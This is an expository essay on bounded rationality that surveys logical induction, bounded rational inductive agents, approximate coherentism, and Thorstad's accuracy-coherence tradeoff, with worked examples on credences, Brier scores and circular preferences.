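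This may surprise modellers, because their approximate methods often give good answers quickly. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that such methods do well only on some inputs, and that the useful task is to find out which. One sufficient condition is low treewidth, which roughly means that the network's links form something close to a tree, with few loops. Suppose the chance of rain each day depends only on whether it rained the day before. Fifty days of weather can turn out in about 10¹⁵ ways, but one can calculate the exact chance of rain on the fiftieth day with 49 small sums, one for each day after the first.

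In this example the agent gets the exact answer without approximating, so only the restriction on inputs helps. Kwisthout (2015) notes that approximation is feasible whenever exact calculation is, and asks whether it is ever feasible under different conditions. The answer depends on what "approximate" means, since an explanation might be nearly as probable as the best one and still differ from it on most of the hypotheses. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, considers three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates one calculation by carrying out another, and finds problems with all of them.

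A bounded agent can be coherent about a subject if it thinks about the subject in a simple enough way, but it may lose accuracy if the subject is not simple. If the season also affects the weather, a forecaster who considers only yesterday's weather can still have perfectly coherent credences, but they will be less accurate than they could have been.

### Credences that no program can compute

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) asks whether any program could calculate coherent credences for all statements about whole numbers. On one demanding version of coherence, an agent must be certain of every arithmetical truth, whether or not anyone can prove it. The language of arithmetic cannot define such credences, so no program can compute them, even with unlimited time.

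A weaker version requires certainty only in what follows from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It also requires credences to add up properly when two statements provably exclude each other. No program can calculate these credences either. If one could, it would give every provable statement a credence of 1 and every refutable statement a credence of 0. One could then sort the provable from the refutable by running the program until its answer was accurate to within a quarter, but no program can do this, by a standard result in logic.

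Mercier and colleagues can offer, at best, a program that prints a series of estimates for each statement, which eventually settles on a coherent credence. The agent can never tell how close the latest estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that such credences are as useless to finite beings as ones that nobody can define.

### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues also settle for coherence in the limit, but they want the agent's credences to be reasonable along the way. They weaken the Dutch book standard so that an agent may lose some money to people who spot her inconsistencies, as long as nobody with limited computing power can profit from them forever.

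Suppose the agent runs a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Every day she posts a price for each share, which is her credence in the statement, and she must buy and sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day *n*, for instance, it might have published every statement with a proof of at most *n* characters.

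The traders in this market are computer programs. Each day a trader produces a plan for how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices. It has to do this in polynomial time, which means its running time on day *n* can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Traders can therefore run for longer as the days pass, but they cannot double their running time every day.

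A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. The holdings have one possible value for each way the statements could still turn out, given the theorems published so far and the rules of propositional logic. Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. If the theorem is published on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it makes 50 cents a day for as long as the market lasts.

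A trader can profit even from statements that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose one can prove that at least one of two statements is true, but cannot prove either of them. A trader buys ten shares in the first at 20 cents each and ten in the second at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the proof appears, the shares are together worth at least $10, whichever statement is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the agent a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit her prices, that is, make unlimited profits from limited risk. This is much less demanding than coherence. A logical inductor can start with a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation, and lose money to a trader who sells her bets on both.

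It is not obvious that anyone can meet even this standard, since there are infinitely many traders. The proof that one can works by letting the agent see the traders' plans before she sets her prices:

1. She takes a single trader's plan for day *n* and looks for prices at which that plan gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the statements turn out. Over all the days, these gains add up to no more than $1.
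2. She gives each trader a budget, so that it cannot run up unlimited losses.
3. She combines all the traders into one giant trader, giving less weight to those further down the list, and sets her prices against that.

The first step requires traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Suppose a statement is true if its own price today is below 50 cents, and false otherwise. Without the restriction, a trader could buy the statement below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, and so win at any price. With the restriction, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

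Several results follow from the criterion, and most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the result were false. Prices must converge. If the price of a statement kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The prices must also be coherent in the limit. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy shares every day, making 10 cents on each.

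A much simpler agent could get every theorem right in the limit by giving each statement a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof appears. A logical inductor has the advantage of learning before the proof appears. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs, and nobody can prove that it will always behave this way. For all large enough *n*, a logical inductor will be almost certain by day *n* that the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take another million years. Similarly, if the digits of π are hard enough to predict, it will learn to give a credence of about 0.1 to a remote digit being 7.

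However, the criterion limits how long the traders can think, while the agent only has to finish each day's calculation eventually. The published algorithm finds prices by trying one set after another, and it tests each set by considering every way the traded statements could be true or false. With 138 statements, it must consider 2¹³⁸ cases for each set of prices, as many as in Cherniak's truth table.

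Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and is "ultimately impractical". Giving the traders less time would make it faster, but the agent would then learn fewer patterns. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, presents logical induction as a method that a "computationally bounded agent" can use to revise its credences before a proof turns up. A computer could do this given enough time and memory, but an agent with a fixed amount of either could not.

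Logical inductors also rely on whatever methods have predicted well so far. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a different approach, in which an agent estimates a mathematical quantity from rough arguments about the quantity itself. The paper's proposed test of a good estimator is that it should not be able to predict its own errors.

### Learning from promises

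A logical inductor produces credences but does not make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts with decisions instead. Suppose an agent can choose either a certain payoff of 0.6 or a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, she should calculate the digit and choose it if it is 1. She cannot do that, and taking the 0.6 seems rational.

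In some problems, logical omniscience also leads to a contradiction. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option that pays 0.5 or a second option that pays 1 if her program would choose the safe one, and 0 otherwise. If she knew she would choose the safe option, she would also know the second was worth more, and would choose that instead. If she knew she would choose the second, she would know it was worth nothing, and would choose the safe one. So no agent can know all the logical facts in this problem and always choose the better option.

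Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent who faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Every time, she chooses an option and estimates what it will pay. She also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that do the same two things. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if she meets two requirements:

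- Her estimates must not be too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she must have good reason to reject it. She has to test it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.9 per test and following its recommendations yields 0.5 on average, then after ten tests the total reward will be about 4 below the prediction. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis as long as she also keeps testing it.

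Suppose she repeatedly chooses between a known payment and a bet on a new, remote digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and promises exactly that amount. The promise is always kept, so eventually she must estimate at least as much as the known payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If she cannot predict the digits, her tests of it will pay 0.5 on average, so she cannot reject it forever either. The same is true of a hypothesis that promises 0.499, or any other amount below 0.5.

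Her estimates must therefore approach the larger of 0.5 and the known payment. Since she must not overestimate, she has to earn that much on average, which she can do only by betting nearly every time the known payment is below 0.5 and taking the payment nearly every time it is above. She ends up behaving like someone with a credence of 0.5 in each digit, although the theory doesn't require her to have credences. In the paradoxical choice above, she learns to take the safe 0.5, because a hypothesis that recommends it and predicts a payoff of 0.5 is always right.

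More generally, if she can quickly identify an option that guarantees a given reward, she will earn at least that much on average in the long run. This protects her from Dutch books in the limit. But Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can be strengthened to make her credences coherent too.

They show how to build such an agent by holding an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, if it can afford to. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and has to stop bidding. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance so that it can eventually afford another test. The allowances shrink over time so that bad hypotheses do less and less damage.

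This agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. If the hypotheses may take time proportional to some function of the number of decisions so far, the agent needs that much time multiplied by a factor that grows without limit, but as slowly as one likes. The extra factor is necessary because, if the agent were only as fast as the hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option, and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis and would have no grounds for rejecting it.

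### Guarantees without a date

Logical induction and the theory of bounded rational inductive agents may both be of no use to an agent who has to decide by Friday. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you change its prices on any finite number of days. A person who lives to eighty has about 29,000 days, so she could post absurd prices on every one of them and still satisfy the criterion, as long as someone continued the series properly after her death. Bounded rational inductive agents have the same freedom, because both of their requirements concern the long run.

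The long run can be very long in this auction. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, that the *i*th hypothesis on the list should receive an allowance of 1/(*n*·*i*²) in round *n*. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends an option that always pays 0.4, the hundredth recommends one that always pays 0.5, and the others promise nothing. The hundredth hypothesis has to save more than 0.4 before it can outbid the first, which takes about 10¹⁷³⁷ rounds with allowances this small. An allowance of 1/(√*n*·*i*²) also satisfies the conditions of the proof and would cut the wait to about 4 million rounds. An agent using either rule is rational by the theory's standard, which gives no reason to prefer the faster one.

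Statisticians constantly rely on guarantees in the limit, but as Mercier and colleagues point out, they also know how fast the errors shrink. A random poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and polling 4,000 would halve it. Nobody has a comparable rate for coherent credences about arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues have some bounds on how fast a logical inductor learns, but describe them as poor.

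Oesterheld and colleagues think that no theory could tell us how best to use ten hours on a particular computer to attack any problem we like, or at what odds to bet on an unproved conjecture, and that it would be naive to hope for one. One alternative, known as bounded optimality, is to look for the best program that a given machine can run, but they note that such programs are generally hard to design.

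The proofs may still be useful as a list of faults to look for. An agent whose credence in a conjecture keeps swinging up and down, with no new evidence, is making the mistake that the buy-low, sell-high trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues also compare a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could reasonably come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. An agent can already follow that example, but the theorems don't specify how many formulas are enough.

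*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) also uses a limited trader, but only on a single day. It takes a finite list of statements whose logical relations are known, and treats the probability that a language model answers "yes" to each as the model's credence. The model should also give the same credence when the question is rephrased or translated. The model's incoherence score is the largest profit a trader could guarantee while buying and selling no more than one share in total. Against the woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the trader would sell half a share in rain and half in no rain, collect 60 cents, and pay out 50 cents whatever the weather, so her score would be 10 cents. If one restricts the trader to simpler trades, the score counts only the inconsistencies those trades can exploit. One can calculate the score before Friday, at least for a short list of statements, but only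 if someone has already worked out how the statements are related.

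## If full coherence is out of reach, is it better to be less incoherent?

We can rank incoherent agents by a score such as the trader's guaranteed profit. Someone whose credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.1 seems to be doing better than someone whose credences add up to 1.2. If so, the ideal may still be useful to a bounded agent, since she can try to get closer to it even if she will never reach it.

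Julia Staffel's 2020 book *Unsettled Thoughts* argues that becoming less incoherent is beneficial even if full coherence is out of reach. As Jackson discusses in *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel compares coherence to learning a language, which is useful even when half learned, and contrasts this with landing a dream job, where the runner-up gets nothing for coming close. The philosopher Lyle Zynda had argued in 1996 that an unattainable ideal can still matter to imperfect agents, as long as it makes sense to call some of them closer to it than others. For coherence, that requires a way to measure how incoherent someone is.

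### Distance and money

One option is to measure the distance between an agent's credences and the nearest coherent ones. The woman with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain can become coherent by lowering each to 0.5. Staffel considers four measures of distance, three of which are easy to calculate here:

- Absolute distance adds up the changes, which gives 0.2.
- Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance on a graph, about 0.14.
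- Chebyshev distance is the largest single change, 0.1.

The fourth, Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes from information theory and compares the ratios between probabilities instead of their differences.

Another option is to measure incoherence by dividing the guaranteed betting loss by the size of the bets, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane did in a series of papers between 2000 and 2003. The loss alone is a poor measure because it also depends on how much someone bets. A bookmaker makes 20 cents if he sells the woman one pair of $1 tickets, and $200 if he sells her a thousand pairs. He could make just as much from someone whose credences add up to 1.0001 if she bought enough tickets.

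"Size" can mean several things. If the bookmaker may trade tickets with at most $1 of prize money in total, he makes 10 cents from the woman, as the trader did. If he may trade one $1 ticket on every proposition, he makes 20 cents. These amounts equal the Chebyshev distance and the absolute distance, respectively. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games between two opponents, guarantees this match for any set of propositions, so the two approaches can give the same measure of incoherence.

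Different measures of incoherence can still rank two people differently. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 in each of rain, no rain, heads and tails. Ben has 0.65 in rain, 0.65 in no rain, and 0.5 each in heads and tails. A bookmaker who can trade one ticket with a $1 prize on each proposition makes 40 cents from Ann and 30 from Ben. A bookmaker limited to $1 of prize money in total makes 10 cents from Ann and 15 from Ben. "Ann is more incoherent than Ben" is therefore true or false only relative to a measure. But if Ann lowers all her credences to 0.55, she halves her loss to either bookmaker. This illustrates Staffel's first argument for approximation, that a bookmaker can extract less from credences as they become less incoherent.

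### Moving straight towards coherence

Staffel's second argument concerns accuracy, and builds on work she did with Glauber De Bona in 2017 and 2018. The philosopher David Thorstad calls the main result Linear Improvement. As Thorstad (2024), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, states it, if *c* is an incoherent set of credences and *c*\* is a coherent set nearest to it, then any set

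λ*c* + (1 − λ)*c*\*, with λ between 0 and 1,

is more accurate than *c* in every possible case. In other words, an agent who moves straight towards the nearest coherent credences becomes more accurate whatever the truth is, even if she stops partway.

The table gives Brier scores for the woman's credences and some alternatives. A lower score is better.

| Rain | No rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
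|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Full correction improves her score by 0.02, the square of the distance she moves. If she moves only halfway, the square of the remaining distance is a quarter as large, so she still gets three quarters of the improvement. That is encouraging for an agent who can only make rough corrections.

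The last two rows show that the theorem guarantees little about other ways of moving toward coherence. Credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain are coherent, but on a dry day they score 1.62, more than three times as bad as the incoherent pair. Their average score is better only if the chance of rain is above about 0.69.

The fourth row is more awkward because it contains the correction many people would make first. Someone who notices that her credences add up to 1.2 may keep her 0.6 in rain and lower her credence in dry weather to 0.4. She is now coherent, but if it stays dry her score worsens from 0.52 to 0.72. The guarantee covers only moves in roughly the right direction, since the only coherent pairs that beat her original credences in both kinds of weather have a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51.

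The choice of distance measure matters here too. By absolute distance, 0.6 and 0.4 are as near to her original credences as 0.5 and 0.5, since either correction changes her credences by 0.2 in total. But moving towards 0.6 and 0.4 makes her Brier score worse on dry days. Linear Improvement therefore holds only if the distance measure suits the scoring rule. Thorstad notes that it holds for a range of plausible combinations of the two.

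A companion result is that if one set of credences is more accurate than another in every possible case, it is also less incoherent. The converse is false, as the pair 0.9 and 0.1 shows, so knowing only that one person is less incoherent than another tells us very little about whose credences are more accurate.

Finding the nearest coherent credences can also be as hard as becoming coherent, because it requires knowing how the propositions are logically related. Staffel does not claim otherwise. According to Jackson, Staffel describes her theory as a way to evaluate thinkers from the outside, which cannot "answer questions about how particular irrational thinkers should reason or change their credences". Staffel regards those questions as largely empirical, about how people reason and how to teach them. Jackson found this a little disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers. She points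 out that moral philosophers work out which norms should guide people's actions without first settling how to teach those norms to children, and that epistemologists could do the same.

### Luck and the second best

In one of Staffel's examples, two logic students consider a statement that is a logical truth, though neither of them knows this. One has a credence of 0.5 in it and the other has a credence of 1. The second student has the coherent credence, but seems to have guessed. Staffel says that 1 is the rational credence to have, although only the first student has reasoned well. Jackson replies that this view assumes everyone's evidence fully supports every logical truth, including those they could never work out, and she doubts that assumption.

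Boris Babic raised a related worry in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021). If incoherent agents revise their credences in the usual Bayesian way, they may become more or less incoherent depending on what they happen to observe.

In an invented example, a man with a storm alarm has a credence of 0.1 that it will go off today. He also has a credence of 0.06 that it will go off and it will rain, and 0.06 that it will go off and stay dry. These two should add up to 0.1 but come to 0.12, so he is slightly incoherent. His credences about a silent alarm are coherent, with 0.1 for silence with rain and 0.8 for silence without rain adding up to his 0.9 for silence. When he finds out whether the alarm has gone off, he divides each relevant credence by his earlier credence in what he has learned.

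- If the alarm stays silent, his credences in rain and no rain become 0.1/0.9 and 0.8/0.9, or about 0.11 and 0.89. They add up to 1, so he is coherent.
- If it goes off, they become 0.06/0.1 and 0.06/0.1, or 0.6 and 0.6. He is now as incoherent as the woman in the earlier example.

He reasons the same way in both cases, so it would be odd to call him more rational when the alarm happens to stay silent. A defender of approximation could reply that the agent's credences were flawed all along and the alarm only magnified the flaw. That seems right, but it means that an agent's current degree of incoherence is a poor guide to how much trouble the incoherence will cause later.

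Economists have a more general reason for caution. *The General Theory of Second Best* (Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, 1956) proves that if an economy must meet several conditions to reach its best possible state, and it cannot meet one of them, then meeting the others is in general no longer best. Meeting one more may even be harmful. A polluting monopoly is a common illustration. Monopolists usually produce too little, so competition would normally help. But if nobody can control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly will increase both production and pollution, and people may end up worse off.

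Credences should fit the evidence as well as each other, so making them more coherent can also make them worse. Suppose it rains on 30% of days like today. A woman has a credence of 0.7 in no rain, which fits the records, but her knee aches and she can't help having a credence of 0.9 in rain. Over many such days, her average Brier score is 0.78, where lower is better. If she makes herself coherent by lowering her credence in no rain to 0.1, she changes her accurate credence to fit her inaccurate one, and her average score rises to 1.14.

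This does not contradict Linear Improvement. The coherent credences nearest to hers are 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, which would bring her average score down to 0.60. But she would have to change the credence she is stuck with to adopt them. The theorem applies to someone who can adjust all her credences together, but bounded agents may be able to adjust only some.

Staffel has an answer to part of this problem. Jackson describes two ways to judge a thinker who should satisfy several norms. The piecemeal strategy measures how far she is from satisfying each norm and combines the results. The bundle strategy works out which credences satisfy all the norms together and measures her distance from those. Staffel thinks the bundle strategy has significant advantages, and the woman with the aching knee illustrates one. If only 0.3 and 0.7 satisfy every norm, her Euclidean distance from them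 increases from 0.6 to about 0.85 when she makes herself coherent, so the change correctly counts as making her worse under the bundle strategy. But anyone who uses this strategy must already know which credences the evidence supports, and could simply adopt them.

### Three cars

The arguments so far compare sets of credences, however the agent formed them. Thorstad instead compares the methods agents use to form judgements and make decisions. He argues that bounded agents often have to choose between a method expected to produce more coherent results and one expected to produce more accurate judgements or better decisions. He models this accuracy-coherence tradeoff on the familiar tradeoff between accuracy and effort, which also occurs often but not always. Where the accuracy-coherence tradeoff occurs, an agent who tries to be as coherent as her limits allow will be less accurate than she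 could have been.

His main example is a person buying a car. All three cars have the automatic transmission she wants, so she looks next at price and then at safety.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

One method is to buy the cheapest car and use safety only to break ties. This is called lexicographic choice, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs. It never leads to circular preferences, but Thorstad calls it "quite a silly way to buy a car", since the buyer would accept a much more dangerous car to save a dollar.

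A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of one star or less. If she compares the cars in pairs, she chooses as follows:

- Between A and B, the prices differ by only $400, so she looks at safety and chooses A.
- Between B and C, the prices differ by only $800, so she looks at safety and chooses B.
- Between C and A, the prices differ by $1,200, so she chooses C.

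Her preferences now form a cycle, like those of the man with the tea, coffee and cocoa. If she sees all three cars together, she rules out A because it costs $1,200 more than C, then chooses B over C for its safety rating. But she would choose A over B if those were the only two cars. This violates property alpha, which the polite dinner guest also violated, though he did so out of good manners and she has no such reason.

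Thorstad says only that the second method is "widely held to yield improvements in decision quality". The two methods differ in the first two comparisons, where the second buyer pays an extra $400 and an extra $800 and gets 1.5 extra stars each time. Over the three comparisons, she pays $1,200 more for three more stars. She does better than the first buyer if a star is worth more than $400 to her, and worse if it is worth less.

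Suppose a star is worth $500 to the buyer. She could instead subtract $500 from the price for every star and choose the car with the lowest result. That gives $17,000 for A, $17,350 for B and $17,300 for C. Her preferences are then transitive and she makes the best choice every time, so she doesn't face a tradeoff. Thorstad replies to such suggestions that bounded agents often can't consider all the available information. That is more convincing for someone comparing forty cars on twenty features than for someone comparing three cars on two. Whether a particular agent faces the tradeoff depends on which other methods she can use.

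The same thing can happen with beliefs. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by going through a list of clues, such as whether each has an airport, starting with the most reliable. If she stops at the first clue that favours one city, a rule known as take-the-best, her judgments never form a cycle. But a city that does well on the first clue will always beat one that does badly on it, whatever the other clues suggest. She might rely less on the first clue by waiting until one city is two clues ahead. Thorstad constructs a case with three cities and five clues in which this more cautious rule leads her to judge A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A.

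These three judgements form a circle, so at least one must be false, but no more than two can be. Someone who ranks the three cities consistently may get all three comparisons right or all three wrong. A rule that occasionally produces a circle can therefore be more accurate than one that never does. Thorstad expects the two-clue rule to be an improvement in many settings, partly because simple counts of clues often predict well, but he leaves a full study of its accuracy to others.

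### Thinking again about breakfast

Agents can also become incoherent by using different methods at different times. Thorstad imagines a shopper who carefully compares two cereals on her first visit and chooses Mighty Muesli over Good Granola. She then buys muesli by default and reconsiders only occasionally, say after a set number of trips. Meanwhile, the boxes of muesli get smaller and more expensive. When she next reconsiders, she switches to granola, even though neither cereal has changed since she bought muesli the week before.

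Buying different cereals in two successive weeks could mean that she likes them equally well, which would be coherent. To rule this out, Thorstad supposes that in the last week she bought muesli, granola was discounted by ten cents and she still didn't take it. If she likes muesli at least as much as discounted granola, and prefers discounted granola to full-price granola, then she must strictly prefer muesli to full-price granola. Similarly, if she buys granola the following week despite a discount on muesli, she must then strictly prefer granola.

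A natural objection is that she has changed her mind. People's preferences may change when their tastes change or they learn something new, and nobody would call that incoherent. Thorstad answers that her tastes haven't changed and she has learned nothing new. She noticed the boxes shrinking at the time, and this week she has only thought about them again.

She could avoid the reversal by following a simple rule every week, such as always buying the higher-quality cereal. She would then keep buying muesli however small and expensive the boxes became. She could also choose muesli once and never reconsider. Either policy would make her more consistent but lead her to worse choices.

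Thorstad tells a similar story about belief, in which the shopper is buying cereal for her Aunt Edna. She works out which cereal Edna would prefer, relies on her memory of that conclusion for some weeks, and then works it out again. Last week she judged that Edna would prefer muesli, and this week granola. She also believes that Edna's preference hasn't changed since then, so her judgements are inconsistent.

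The story about belief is the stronger of the two. Someone who takes the usual box from the shelf without thinking may not be expressing a preference between the cereals, and so may have none to contradict the following week. The shopper who relies on her memory does have a belief about Edna, and it is out of date.

Staffel accepts a similar compromise. She thinks people have outright beliefs as well as credences because treating a very probable claim as certain simplifies their reasoning. Someone who is 98% sure that a shop is open just plans to go there. To remain coherent, they would have to adjust all their other credences to match, and the calculation would take more effort than the simplification saves. As Jackson explains, Staffel's solution is to leave the other credences alone and tolerate the slight incoherence that results.

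### Are clever creatures less coherent?

Thorstad traces the tradeoff to variety and complexity. Variety makes an agent more likely to have a method that suits the problem in front of her, but she may also apply different methods to the same problem on different days. Complexity means that an agent who can use a lot of information has to decide each time how much of it to use and how long to think about it. The car buyer sensibly looks at safety only when the prices are close, but this also makes her preferences circular.

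Thorstad supports the point about complexity by comparing species. Researchers have documented many kinds of incoherence in humans and fewer in other animals, and most of the animal examples come from relatively sophisticated species, such as chimpanzees, bonobos and starlings. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, a short version of the argument, he writes that "an incoherent rat is a noteworthy scientific finding". He suggests that complex thinking creates more opportunities for incoherence, and that sophisticated creatures accept the risk because such thinking makes them more accurate.

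This comparison is suggestive, but it has obvious weaknesses. Psychologists have run far more tests of coherence on people than on rats, and they can ask people questions that they can't ask rats. A creature with few beliefs also has few chances to contradict itself. Thorstad extends the trend to plants, saying that nobody has credibly documented incoherence in them, but it is unclear whether plants have preferences that could be incoherent. He has since devoted a paper to the idea, *The complexity-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, which Marcus Arvan (2025) featured on the website New Work in Philosophy as forthcoming in *Mind*.

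### How the tradeoff fits with the theorems

Linear Improvement guarantees that an incoherent agent can become more accurate by moving towards coherence, but the tradeoff implies that agents often become less accurate when they try to be more coherent. Thorstad reconciles the two by separating credences from the procedures that produce them. The theorem compares two sets of credences, regardless of how they were produced. A real agent can't just replace one set with the other. She has to change how she thinks, which may produce quite different credences. Thorstad connects this with Simon's later distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns the results of deliberation, and procedural rationality, which concerns deliberation itself.

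Suppose a forecaster estimates the chances of rain and of no rain separately, because that is the only way she can use everything she knows. On nine days out of ten she gives 0.85 to what happens and 0.25 to what doesn't, and on the tenth day she reverses them. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.205. Her colleague always gives 0.5 to each, which is coherent, but his average score is 0.5.

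Linear Improvement still holds for the forecaster. If she took 0.05 off each of her credences, she would be coherent and her average score would fall to 0.200. She should do this if she can do it in her head. But the improvement of 0.005 is much smaller than the 0.295 she would lose by adopting her colleague's procedure. With errors this small, she might do better to spend any extra time observing the weather.

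The example also suggests a compromise that Thorstad discusses in a footnote. An agent could first choose a broad kind of method for its accuracy, then apply it as coherently as possible. He isn't opposed to giving coherence some weight at the second stage, but he thinks giving it complete priority might be too strong. The woman who kept her 0.6 credence in rain and lowered the other to 0.4 shows why, since even a small correction can reduce accuracy if it goes in the wrong direction.

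Bounded agents can face the tradeoff, but how often they do is much less certain. Thorstad's examples prove that a less coherent method can beat a more coherent one. To argue that this is common, he relies on claims he calls plausible or widely held, such as that having more methods makes an agent more accurate up to a point. He acknowledges that a general proof would be "a harrowing task". It would require tracing a method's effects on a lifetime of judgements and then choosing measures of accuracy and coherence, and the answer might depend on which measures are chosen. The example of Ann and Ben shows that this choice can matter even with four credences.

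If Thorstad is right, anyone who thinks bounded agents should be as coherent as possible has three options. They can say that coherence is a special requirement of rationality, and admit that it often isn't what an agent ought to aim for. They can insist on coherence even when it leads to worse beliefs and decisions, and explain why anyone should want it then. Or they can weigh coherence against accuracy, and abandon the claim that agents should be as coherent as possible. The third option seems the most reasonable, but nobody has said how much accuracy an agent should give up for a given amount of coherence. Someone who cares about coherence only because it makes beliefs more accurate or decisions better would presumably say none.

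### Rejecting evidence that doesn't fit

Computer simulations can measure what Thorstad's examples leave open, at least for a particular procedure. Trpin and Justin (2025), in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulated agents who reject new evidence when it would make their picture of the world less coherent. Coherence here is the degree to which beliefs fit together, not obedience to the probability axioms, which all the agents satisfy. One measure divides the probability that a set of claims are all true by what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated. If a restaurant is crowded half the time, noisy half the time, and both 40% of the time, the result is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. Anything above 1 means the claims support each other.

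Two episodes from physics motivated the study. In 2011 an experiment seemed to show that particles called neutrinos travel faster than light. Many physicists suspected an error because the result conflicted so badly with established theory, and the cause turned out to be a faulty cable connection. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the charge of the electron. Later experimenters often got better values, but scientists discounted those that differed too much from his, which delayed the correction by decades.

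In the simplest version of the simulation, agents learn about a garden in which clouds affect rain and the use of a sprinkler, which in turn affect whether the grass is wet. The agents know which events affect which, but have to learn the probabilities. They make 100 observations in each of 50 rounds. Ordinary agents learn from all of them. After each round, filtering agents compare the most probable state of the garden under their old and new probabilities, and reject all of that round's observations if the new state is less coherent.

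Trpin and Justin then corrupted the evidence in two ways. In one set of runs, they flipped some of the observed values at random, so that rain might appear as no rain. In another, they drew some of the observations from a garden with the wrong probabilities, as a sprinkler company might do to play down the effect of rain. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each agent's final probabilities were from the truth, where 0 means a perfect match.

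Filtering helped most when 30% of the values were flipped and the agents started with good estimates, each within 0.05 of the truth. Filtering agents then finished 0.59 closer to the truth than ordinary agents. The advantage shrank to 0.12 when the starting estimates could be off by up to 0.4. With only 5% of the values flipped, filtering made little difference to agents who started with good estimates, and left those with poor ones up to 0.08 further from the truth. When the evidence was systematically biased, filtering never helped, and it left agents up to 0.14 further from the truth. In one pair of biased runs, the ordinary agent moved steadily towards the truth while the filtering agent moved away from it.

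Heavy noise hurts agents who believe everything. If 30% of values are flipped, an event that occurs on 10% of days will appear to occur on 34% of them, and more observations won't correct the error. An agent whose estimates are already good is better off learning nothing from such evidence. But she would also do well to ignore it without checking its coherence, so stubbornness may account for much of the coherence filter's benefit. Trpin and Justin likewise attribute the benefit to the filter's conservatism, which blocks some good evidence along with the bad.

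To use the filter well, an agent would need to know that her starting beliefs are good and that the errors in her evidence are frequent and random. The physicists of 2011 had good reason to trust their theory. When a result didn't fit it, they examined the experiment until they found the cable, whereas the simulated agents had no way to investigate their evidence.

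## What has incoherence cost in practice?

By the Dutch book theorem, a bookmaker could always take money from an incoherent agent who bets at her own prices. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature to find out whether this happens to real people. They found 107 articles that mentioned money pumps or Dutch books together with transitivity or intransitivity. They checked the titles and abstracts, and read the whole article if it seemed to test the risk. None of the articles described a person who had been continually exploited through circular preferences.

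They made similar searches for three other rules of coherence:

| Rule | Material searched | Evidence of a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences are transitive | 107 articles | None |
| Choosing and pricing give the same ranking | 1,036 articles | Four studies tested for one |
| Rewording the options makes no difference | 11 articles, the relevant references in a 1998 review, and 237 later articles that cited it | Indirect, from negotiation experiments |
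| Adding an option does not reverse a preference between the others | 200 articles | None |

The negotiation experiments took place in business courses where the number of deals a student made could affect the course grade. Students usually made more deals when the instructions described the stakes as gains rather than losses. But describing the stakes as losses sometimes led to higher combined profits, so it is hard to say which group did worse because of the wording.

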